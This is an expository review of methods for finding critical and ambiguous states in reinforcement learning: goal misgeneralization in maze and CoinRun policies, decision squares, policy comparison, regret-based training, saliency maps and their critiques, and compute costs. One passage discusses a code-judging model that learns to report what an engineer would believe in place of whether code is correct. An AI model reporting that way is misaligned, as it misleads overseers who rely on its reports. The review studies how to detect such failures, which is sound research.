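Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under every training condition. An *ambiguous state* can then be defined as one where two such goals, R and R′, have no best action in common:

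A*(s, R) ∩ A*(s, R′) = ∅

Here A*(s, R) is the set of actions that are best in state s for goal R. If two goals have the same best policies in training, a policy that is best for both never reaches an ambiguous state there, because the goals would then require different behaviour. Ambiguous states therefore arise mainly in new environments, although a few also occur in training if the two goals agree there almost always but not always.

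The definition works only with a list of candidate goals, much as whether a state is critical depends on which actions one compares. Without one, someone could invent a goal to match any behaviour outside training, and every new state would be ambiguous. For example, "Go to the cheese if it is in the corner, and otherwise stand still" also fits the mouse's training perfectly.

An ambiguous state can have a small value gap. If the policy otherwise goes to the cheese, one wrong step at a junction lowers the return by only about 2%, like a wrong move at the bottleneck in the walled maze. A search for large value gaps would probably miss such a junction, even though a mouse that heads for the corner and stays there gets no reward.

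The value estimates may also reflect the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a game in which a character must reach a coin, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. The policy learned to move right, while the critic learned to assign high value to a location. Value gaps computed from such a critic would reflect a goal that the policy doesn't pursue.

A few exceptions in training can determine which goal the policy learns. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the policy to collect coins anywhere. The maze policy, however, kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

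Telling which goal a policy is pursuing takes some care, because a policy can reach an object by accident. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a policy that moved at random usually reached one of the objects in a small maze before time ran out, though it took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained policy. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard policy did only 3.63% better than a program that ran and jumped to the right at random, perhaps because the policy was better at avoiding monsters.

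### Decision squares

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze policies in detail. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. Mini and colleagues define the *decision square* as the place where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. Up to that point, the mouse's moves are consistent with pursuing either goal.

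They ran the policy in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model (logistic regression) that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time in mazes it had not been fitted to. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when these distances were short:

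- the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese

The choice is therefore partly predictable, but the three distances eliminate only about two-fifths of the baseline's errors. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Removing it reduces accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two lowers it by less than one percentage point.

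Mini and colleagues interpret the effect of the third distance as a sign that visual closeness attracts the policy, since a policy that only sought the shortest route would depend only on the number of steps. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, including the original network. The first two distances always had the expected effect, but the third had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

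Mini and colleagues then examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. They inspected the channels visually and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the policy uses these channels, they replaced the values with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the policy's behavior.

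| Channels replaced | What the researchers measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed without that restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | How often the top action at the decision square changed | 11% | 40% |
| 11 cheese channels | Average change in action probabilities across the maze | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | Average change in action probabilities across the maze | 0.60% | 0.54% |

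In the first row, which covers 200 mazes, the cheese in the last column was always in a different place. The difference between 40% and 11% is good evidence that the policy uses these channels to locate the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry something else. The effect nearly disappears when averaged over every square of 30 mazes. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but one likely reason is that the cheese's position makes little difference at most squares. An experimenter who tested the channels only at random squares could easily have dismissed them.

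Mini and colleagues could also often send the mouse to a part of the maze by setting the corresponding number in one of these channels to a high value. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too. They also recorded how the network's activity changed when cheese was present, and subtracting this pattern made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the corner drew the mouse there, and both changes worked when combined. The policy seems to have learned both goals, with the maze's layout helping to determine which one it pursues.

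### Comparing two policies

Mini and colleagues knew which states to examine because they already had two goals in mind. Another approach is to compare two policies and look for states where they act differently.

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, call any state where two policies choose different actions a *disagreement state*. Their program finds such states as follows:

1. Let one policy, the leader, play the game, and at each step check what the other policy would do.
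2. When the two differ, save the game and let the other policy play for a few steps (five in the game Frogger, ten in a highway simulation).
3. Restore the saved game and continue with the leader.
4. Repeat the process with the roles reversed, since the leader determines which states come up.

Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank each disagreement by how far apart the two policies end up:

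importance = |V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the other policy)|

V is the sum of both policies' value estimates, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8 for one final state and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. The five most important disagreements become video clips, and people identified the better policy more reliably with these clips than with HIGHLIGHTS. Amitai and Amir argue that separate summaries of two good policies may show the same important states and the same correct actions, a problem also seen with the CartPole policies of Pouget and colleagues.

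Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, looks for the state where switching policies would matter most. The agent follows policy π₀ until it first reaches state s*, then either continues or switches permanently to policy π₁:

impact(s*) = V(π₀ throughout) − V(π₀ until s*, then π₁)

Both values are measured from the start of the episode, so a state that the agent rarely reaches has little impact. Lee tested this in a small grid with a goal and a lava square, where moves sometimes slip sideways. One policy was optimal and the other took the shortest path. The values of the two policies' next actions differed most at a square beside the lava, by 0.066. But the optimal policy seldom goes there, so the impact of switching was only 0.008. The highest impact was 0.029, at a square next to the start where the agent can easily slip.

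This weighting makes sense for explaining ordinary behaviour, but it is a drawback when looking for ambiguous states. If the cheese is almost always in the corner, states that separate the two goals have almost no impact. Finding those states would require starting situations from the environments where people plan to use the policy. Lee's method also needs a complete table of states, which rules out most large environments.

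Two policies may disagree at a state because one is less skilled, even if training didn't leave the goal open there. The more serious problem is that two policies can share a mistake. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization in policies trained from different random seeds. Two mice that both run to the corner would agree at most decision squares, so comparing them would reveal little. Comparing the policy with one trained to go to the cheese wherever it is would reveal the ambiguous states, but whoever trained the second policy would already have noticed the ambiguity.

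### Choosing training environments by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, search for ambiguous situations automatically and train on them. They call the true goal's rival the *proxy goal*. A maze layout is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does clearly worse than the best possible on the true goal. The search looks for layouts with high *regret*:

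regret = best possible return in the layout − the policy's return there

Standard training maximises the average return, which rare layouts barely affect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of the training layouts are distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and training may well stop before correcting this. Minimising the *highest* regret over all layouts doesn't allow this, since a single layout where the mouse misses the cheese is enough to make that regret large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of these layouts.

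Real algorithms only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing layouts from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The simpler algorithm samples new layouts, estimates the policy's regret in each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the layouts it has kept.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training failed until about 10% of the layouts were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. When ACCEL could use the exact best return for each layout, it was robust in all three games at every non-zero share tested. With no distinguishing layouts, it succeeded only if its changes to the layouts could create some.

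The exact best return is rarely available, so the practical version estimates regret using the highest return the policy has achieved in that layout. This works badly when the policy has never done well there, because the estimated regret is close to zero. In one game, the mouse collects keys and earns rewards for opening chests with them. Most training layouts had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was a good proxy goal. In the rare layouts with many keys and few chests, the policy was unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training in this game.

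Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They combined a new estimate, based on negative advantages, with a new level generator, and together these consistently did better than earlier methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed to improve generalisation overall, so we don't yet know whether the estimate would also help with mistaken goals.

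Regret-based search doesn't require anyone to name the proxy goal, but it does need a generator that can produce layouts that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and a reward that is correct in those layouts. High regret also doesn't explain why the policy failed, so a person would have to watch the mouse to see whether it ran to the corner or got lost.

### Finding rival goals that nobody suspected

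The main objection to searching for ambiguous states is that researchers must already suspect what the rival goals are to know where to look. Langosco and colleagues designed the maze to have a particular ambiguity, and Mini and colleagues defined decision squares by that ambiguity. If the policy had learned to avoid long corridors, for example, decision squares would have been the wrong places to look.

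One response is to test many goals at once. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze policies to find objects of particular colours and shapes, some of them with two different goals in succession. They then tested each policy on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score:

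P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores 2 points higher than the other object, for example, the policy chooses A 88% of the time. In policies trained without distractor objects, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. These policies thus had fairly coherent preferences between objects, although they never had to choose between them during training.

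Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more to a mouse trained to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Which feature a policy follows seems to depend on the details of the objects and the training, so it is risky to guess.

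Brown and Young also built a model that predicts a policy's preferences from its training history. When they fitted it only to policies trained on one goal, it still predicted the preferences of policies trained on two. A person could use these predictions to choose which pairs to test first. But the scores cover only the colours and shapes the researchers chose, so they would not show a preference for a corner of the maze.

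A language model can suggest additions to such a list. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the researchers described the mouse's task to a language model and asked how training might go wrong. The model suggested, among other things, that the policy might learn to go to a fixed cheese location. This is correct, but the prompt explained that the policy had to generalise to other environments, and the cheese maze was already a published example. Finding a rival goal that no researcher had described would be a harder test.

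Nobody can read the maze network's 3.5 million parameters, but a person can read a policy that is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. Reading the tree was enough to see that the policy had not learned the general task, and tests with the goal and lava in new places confirmed this. But the policy got stuck in those tests, which by Langosco and colleagues' definition looks more like a failure of capability than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

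Automated comparison already works on a large scale for language models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compares twelve models' responses to more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which two values conflict. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their specifications (the documents that set out how they should behave) 5 to 13 times as often. Nobody had to guess in advance which scenarios would cause trouble, but the scenarios came from a list of values, and the method misses cases where all twelve models make the same mistake.

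Friedl and colleagues describe a harder case, in which nobody can supply the correct reward in the ambiguous states. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct from examples that an engineer has labeled without mistakes. The goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think" fit this training data equally well. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training does not favor any model over others that do equally well on the training data, it may produce one that pursues the goal of reporting what the engineer would think.

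A regret-based search that relied on the engineer's labels would miss the problem, because a model that predicts those labels has zero regret even on the code where it is wrong. Comparing policies doesn't require labels. If one model reports bugs and another predicts the engineer's opinion, their outputs will differ on the code with subtle bugs, which the engineer can then examine more closely. But this works only if training has produced at least one model of each kind.

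## Saliency maps: which parts of a state the policy responds to

The methods so far look for important states. A *saliency map* instead starts from a single state and marks the parts of the observation that most affect the policy's output, usually as a coloured overlay on the screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use such maps, mostly on Atari games.

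Saliency maps and value gaps can't replace each other. When the ball is about to pass above the Pong paddle, a large value gap shows that the move matters, but not whether the policy relies on the ball, the paddle or the displayed score. A saliency map can also be bright in a state where no action affects the outcome. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studied a Pong policy that often won with a shot its opponent couldn't return. After that shot, neither paddle could change the result, so the value gap must have been close to zero, but the map was bright around the ball.

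### Three ways to make a map

The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's output f changes with a tiny change in each pixel xᵢ:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

Gradient-based saliency maps are quick to compute, and Wang, Schaul and colleagues used them to inspect their dueling network. But they measure the effect of tiny changes to individual pixels, which may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game, and Greydanus and colleagues found the maps hard to interpret.

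They therefore blur a small patch of the picture, which makes the position of a ball uncertain without adding new edges, as a grey square would:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + blurred I × M

Here I is the original picture, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance. The saliency of that point is the change in the policy's logits z or, for a second map, in the estimated state value V:

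policy saliency = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

value saliency = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 picture gives 256 scores. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes a related method that hides whole objects and records how much the value of the chosen action falls.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that these scores also pick up changes unrelated to the choice of action. Removing the queen from a chess position lowers the value of nearly every move, so the queen looks important even when it has no part in the move to be explained. Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), works as follows:

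1. Remove one feature, such as a chess piece, and recompute the action values.
2. Turn the values into shares with softmax, before and after the removal. Call the drop in the chosen action's share Δp.
3. Compute the shares again for the other actions only, and measure the KL divergence D between the shares after and before the removal.
4. Set K = 1/(1 + D) and combine the two numbers:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

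The score is high if removing the feature makes the chosen action less attractive relative to the others, without changing how the others compare with each other. In an invented example, the chosen action is worth 2 and two other actions are worth 1 each.

| Piece removed | Values afterwards (chosen move first) | Fall in the chosen move's value | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
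| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA correctly ignores the queen. The pawn affects only a rival move, but its score is close to the knight's. With just two equally good alternatives, D can't exceed 0.69, so the penalty stays small. The penalty can be larger in a real position with dozens of legal moves. SARFA is mainly a way to score changes, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) notes that it can be used with different ways of altering the input.

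A poor saliency map can be worse than none. Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players, who solved 56.67% without a map, 72.41% with SARFA maps, 40.84% with maps based on the scores of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with maps based on the fall in the chosen move's value. The paper's text describes the last kind as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures.

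But the puzzles test whether a map points people to a good move, not whether it shows what a policy responds to. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead using a heuristic evaluation, so there was no learned policy to explain. SARFA also can't show that an empty square matters, because it only removes pieces. It removes them one at a time, so it can miss two pieces that do the same job, like the two motorway exits.

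### Reading a strategy from a map

While the Pong policy was preparing its winning shot, the saliency map was bright around the policy's paddle and almost dark around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the policy was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves and would not be robust against other opponents. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the opponent. They also blurred only the latest frame, and the network had a memory. That memory may already have held information from earlier frames about where the ball was going, in which case the ball mattered a great deal even though the map was almost dark around it.

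The researchers tested whether their saliency maps could expose a cue they had planted. They trained some policies to imitate an expert, with the expert's next action encoded as a hint in a few pixels at the top of the screen, and trained others with random values in those pixels. The two kinds of policy played so similarly that the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching, but the maps clearly showed which ones used the hints. They also showed 31 students videos of one policy of each kind playing Breakout. The share of students who judged the policy without hints to be more robust was 35.5% without maps and 58.1% with them.

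This is good evidence that a map can reveal a policy's reliance on a small, separate cue. But in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had added the cue themselves. A strategy such as aiming is harder to check because it doesn't correspond to any particular group of pixels.

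### Editing the game to test the explanation

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about a policy's behaviour. Those 11 papers contained 46 claims. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be the policy's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that a policy had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

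Atrey and colleagues propose that a claim based on a saliency map should specify what is salient, what the policy has learned to recognise, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the game in a way that should leave the claim true and check whether the map changes as expected. They used ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers edit the state directly. The game draws the edited state normally, whereas blurring can produce a picture the game would never show, and the network's output on such a picture may mean little. They tested three claims with gradient, blurring and object-based maps.

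In Breakout, strong policies often break a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall, and saliency maps tend to be bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues first tested whether this brightness means the policy has learned to aim at tunnels. If it does, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but the original pattern didn't return.

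The second was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The policy might have been using the score to track its position on a familiar route. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. The policy's performance fell by different amounts, but the score stayed about as bright on the map as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

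In the same game, an enemy's distance was only weakly correlated with its saliency over 1,000 frames, and the direction of the correlation differed from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04. The saliency maps had suggested a stronger link, because enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached, as if the policy had learned to watch for nearby enemies.

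Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish them. Their results undermine the explanations drawn from the maps more than the maps themselves. The Breakout map may have been accurate if the policy responds to bricks in particular places and never learned the general idea of a tunnel. In Amidar, changing the score made the policy perform worse, so the map correctly highlighted the score, but the brightness of the highlight didn't show how the policy used it.

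A map can still be a useful place to start. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that a weak Ms. Pac-Man policy barely responded to the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the policy received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

### Newer tests

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) accept much of this criticism and try to use maps more rigorously. They label the objects in a fixed set of 50 observations and add up the saliency within each object repeatedly throughout training. Because the observations stay the same, any change in the result must come from the network, not from the size or colour of the objects. They then check the results against the policy's behaviour.

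The main method, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in policies trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action values, but only about 20% in policies trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

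Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN policies lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO policies played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the policies. Three other saliency methods also showed the over-reliance on bricks.

In a version of Pong with a second ball that brought no reward, the policies' maps still showed some saliency for that ball. When the researchers made it possible to reach only one of the two balls, the policies sometimes went for the one that brought no reward. This behavior would be easy to miss in an ordinary score.

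These experiments respond well to the complaint that nobody tests what saliency maps suggest. They cover ten policies per algorithm in Breakout, and the maps indicated which change to the game would hurt performance. The method requires someone to list the objects in advance, so it could miss an unexpected cue. The colour test shows that some policies depend on how the bricks look, but it doesn't show what they use the bricks for.

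More fundamentally, we can't check whether a saliency map is right, because nobody knows the true reasons for a trained network's choices. Maier and colleagues have started to build a system where those reasons are known. They rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, and its memory and screen exactly matched those of a standard emulator on 64 games.

In Space Invaders, the joystick moves a cannon, but the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is exactly zero because the cannon's position is a whole number. A map based on that gradient would show no effect from the joystick. If the position is smoothed, the map correctly places the whole effect on the cannon. A gradient can therefore miss an obvious cause, though this example concerns the console and not a policy. Maier and colleagues haven't yet compared saliency methods or studied a trained policy on their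 system. For now, the best check on a map is to change the game or the network and watch what the policy does, as Mini and colleagues did with the channels that track the cheese.

### Maps and reward bars

Even an accurate map helps only if people can use it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared maps with another kind of explanation, *reward decomposition*. It splits each action value into parts, one for each type of reward c:

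Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A person can then see, for example, that a policy prefers an attack because it predicts the attack will destroy an enemy fort, not because it predicts the attack will protect a friendly one. The researchers displayed the parts as bars.

In one study, 124 people with no training in AI watched a policy play a simple strategy game built for the study, in which it had to attack one of four areas at each turn. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both. Everyone went through the same 14 decisions, predicting each before seeing the policy's choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the policy worked.

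Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, the bars improved descriptions significantly (p = 0.012), but the maps did not (p = 0.086).

The bars and maps drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the policy tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed that the policy expected penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy had also seen the bars. The policy had learned these values while still taking random actions, some of which hit friendly targets. Of the 15 people who mentioned that the policy behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. This suggests, though only weakly, that the maps helped people notice the change, since about half of all participants saw maps and seven or eight of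 the 15 would be expected by chance.

Neither the saliency maps nor the bars consistently helped people predict the policy's next action. In one decision that depended on the policy's own health, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong, while some people who saw both used the maps to get it right. In three other decisions, the group that saw both did worst and the group that saw neither did best. People who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

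### Maps on selected states

Anderson and colleagues themselves chose the decisions to explain, but someone who wants to understand a policy first has to find states worth explaining. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) therefore added saliency maps to the clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the summary method based on value gaps.

The study used three Pac-Man policies trained with different rewards. One learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips chosen at random from normal play, with or without LRP maps. They then described each policy's strategy, picked the objects most important to it, and judged which of two policies would score higher.

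| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for picking important objects | Correct comparisons of two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Without maps, choosing the clips by value gap significantly improved both results. Adding maps made no significant difference to either. People who saw maps with the selected clips wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies, scoring 2.13 instead of 1.50, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

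The written answers suggest that the two methods give people different information. The selected clips helped people identify the policy's goals, such as eating power pellets or chasing blue ghosts. The saliency maps helped them see that the policy relied mostly on the area around Pac-Man.

Part of the problem was that people found the maps hard to use. People who saw maps mentioned them in fewer than a third of their explanations, and some complained that the highlighting was hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people thought a policy was good because its map was bright in many places, when the policy hadn't yet learned what was important. People with AI experience seemed to benefit more from maps when comparing policies, but only 17 of them did that task.

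The maps also did little to explain why the policy chose one action over another. Huber and colleagues scrambled the network's layers one after another to check whether the maps depended on what it had learned. They found that the maps did, but depended too little on the final layers, which turn the network's representation of the game into a value for each action. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), kept the selected clips and replaced the maps with reward bars.

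## Cost and coverage in large environments

Finding critical states in a large environment is hard for two reasons. Scoring one state accurately can take tens of thousands of simulated steps, and a state that the policy reaches once in 100,000 runs will probably be missing from the collected data. More computing power helps with scoring but helps much less with coverage, because even a perfect scoring method can rank only the states in that data.

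### What replaying costs

To measure true criticality, Grushin and colleagues cut each replay short after h steps:

h = ⌈log_γ ε⌉

Here ε is the share of the effect that the cut may leave out, and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule follows from discounting, because if a change affects rewards equally at every later step, the steps after h carry a fraction γʰ of the total weight. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, h is 299 steps. With γ = 0.999, which gives more weight to distant rewards, h is 2,995 steps. A 299-step replay would miss a mistake whose only consequence comes 1,000 steps later, but with γ = 0.99 that consequence would also have almost no effect on training.

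Scoring every step of a 1,000-step episode with 100 trials per step then takes:

1,000 × 100 × 299 ≈ 30 million simulated steps

A hundred trials is a modest number, since it gives the average return only to within about 0.2 when returns have a standard deviation of 1. Halving that error takes four times as many trials. The total also covers only one number of random actions, whereas Grushin and colleagues tested six. They used a single moment per episode, and collecting 1,000 moments for each of four policies still took about a week on a machine with one graphics card. At their minimum of ten trials, that comes to roughly 110 million steps.

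These figures assume a deterministic simulator that can save and restore its state. If it can't, each trial has to be replayed from the start, which adds 500 steps on average and raises the total from 30 million steps to about 80 million. If the environment is random, the undisturbed policy also needs 100 trials per step, which doubles the original 30 million to 60 million. A physical robot making 20 decisions a second would need 17 days of nonstop operation for 30 million steps, and someone would have to reset the robot and its surroundings 100,000 times.

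### The same cost in tokens

A language model's state is easy to restore, but every continuation uses tokens. Sampling 100 continuations at each of the 144 sentences in an average chain from Bogdan and colleagues' study, at about 2,100 tokens each, takes about 30 million tokens for one answer. That is feasible for a few answers, but training involves many thousands. Chen and colleagues' nested sampling, with 32 continuations per turn, was practical because they measured only two candidate turns per task, before training began.

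Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured the token use of a much sparser version during training. They cut each answer at five places, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment of the answer with the change in success rate across it. If the 20 continuations are half as long as the answer on average, they add ten answers' worth of tokens to every answer. This estimate fits their measurement that continuations took 91% of all generated tokens. For the same number of tokens, the model received 50 updates, compared with 584 under ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final result.

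After the same number of updates, the model trained with step rewards was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on new mathematics problems than the model trained without them, but it was 14.3 points less accurate when both used the same number of tokens. Token counts somewhat overstate the extra computation, because a computer can generate continuations in large batches and never has to train on them. Even with equal training time, though, the model with step rewards was 7.8 points less accurate. With only one continuation per cut, continuations still took 70% of the tokens, and the model was 6.8 points less accurate at equal tokens and 2.2 points less accurate at equal training time.

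These figures are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On three other models with up to 4 billion parameters, the deficit at equal tokens was 8 to 10 points. In separate runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no version of the step rewards beat ordinary training, even without matching token counts.

Choosing *prompts* took much less compute. Singh and colleagues predicted the success rate on each candidate prompt from a single pass through the model, then trained mostly on prompts with predicted rates closest to 50%, where a group of attempts is most likely to have mixed results. With an equal number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the same model and by 1.7 points on a smaller one. The benefit is small, since ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of this method's accuracy.

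### Cheaper scores

Value gaps, policy entropy and trained masks avoid replaying every state. Each needs only one pass through a network per state, although the mask requires training first.

| Score | What it needs | Where it breaks down | Largest systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | Action values, or a substitute computed from action probabilities | Wrong estimates, especially for actions the policy rarely takes | Atari games, simulated highway driving, a real robot arm |
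| Policy entropy | Action probabilities | Confident mistakes, and choices that make no difference | Language models with 32 billion parameters |
| Trained mask | A simulator and a training run for each policy | Effects that cancel, and second chances that hide a state's importance | StarCraft II, a football exercise with three cooperating agents |

By comparison, Grushin and colleagues measured true criticality itself only in Pong and Beamrider.

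The football exercise comes from *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), which extends StateMask to several agents. Each agent trains its own mask together with its policy. Every 50 steps, the agents share the states that their masks rate as most critical, and each then spends less effort testing similar states. Training took 10 million steps per agent, a third of the steps needed to score a single long episode by replaying. With up to four agents, it took 10 to 14 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

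Maliha and Hougen then randomised the actions in the states that each method picked. Across four environments, the reward fell by 15.0% to 16.2% with MAGIC-MASK and by 11.6% to 12.4% with StateMask. In the football exercise, where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, the reward fell by 3.25 with MAGIC-MASK and by 2.00 with another method.

As in the fidelity test, a larger drop is better. But Maliha and Hougen also describe MAGIC-MASK's drop as the smallest, which contradicts their figures, and they report an average reward of 22.5 in Pong, where a perfect game scores 21. The compared policies were trained differently, so a larger drop may reflect a more fragile policy rather than a better choice of states. In Pong, each agent played in its own copy of the game, so there were no joint decisions to find. The results are too inconsistent to show whether sharing the lists helps.

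### Gaps that fade during training

A value gap can also shrink while the policy keeps performing well. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the variance of action values throughout training in a cliff maze and a highway simulator. They reduced the share of random actions either on a fixed schedule or only when the average reward improved.

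In the maze, both kinds of agent had similar final rewards, and both visited the narrow gap between the cliffs about 6,000 times. Under the fixed schedule, the variance in the gap rose and later faded, although the cliffs were still just as dangerous. Under the adaptive schedule, it stayed high. On the highway, the researchers tested four hand-designed dangerous situations. The variance declined in all four after about 1,000 episodes with the fixed schedule, while rewards kept improving, but in only one with the adaptive schedule.

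Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that agents need varied experience in critical states to keep recognising them. The maze results don't fully fit this explanation, because the agents that lost the distinction had tried the moves more evenly, including the fatal ones. The researchers also warn that a high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty rather than the importance of the choice. The cause is unclear, but someone who computes value gaps only from the finished policy may miss a danger that an earlier saved version would have revealed.

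### States that never come up

Researchers usually collect the states they want to rank by running the policy. Suppose a car meets a particular dangerous junction in one run out of 100,000. The chance that the junction appears anywhere in 1,000 recorded runs is:

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

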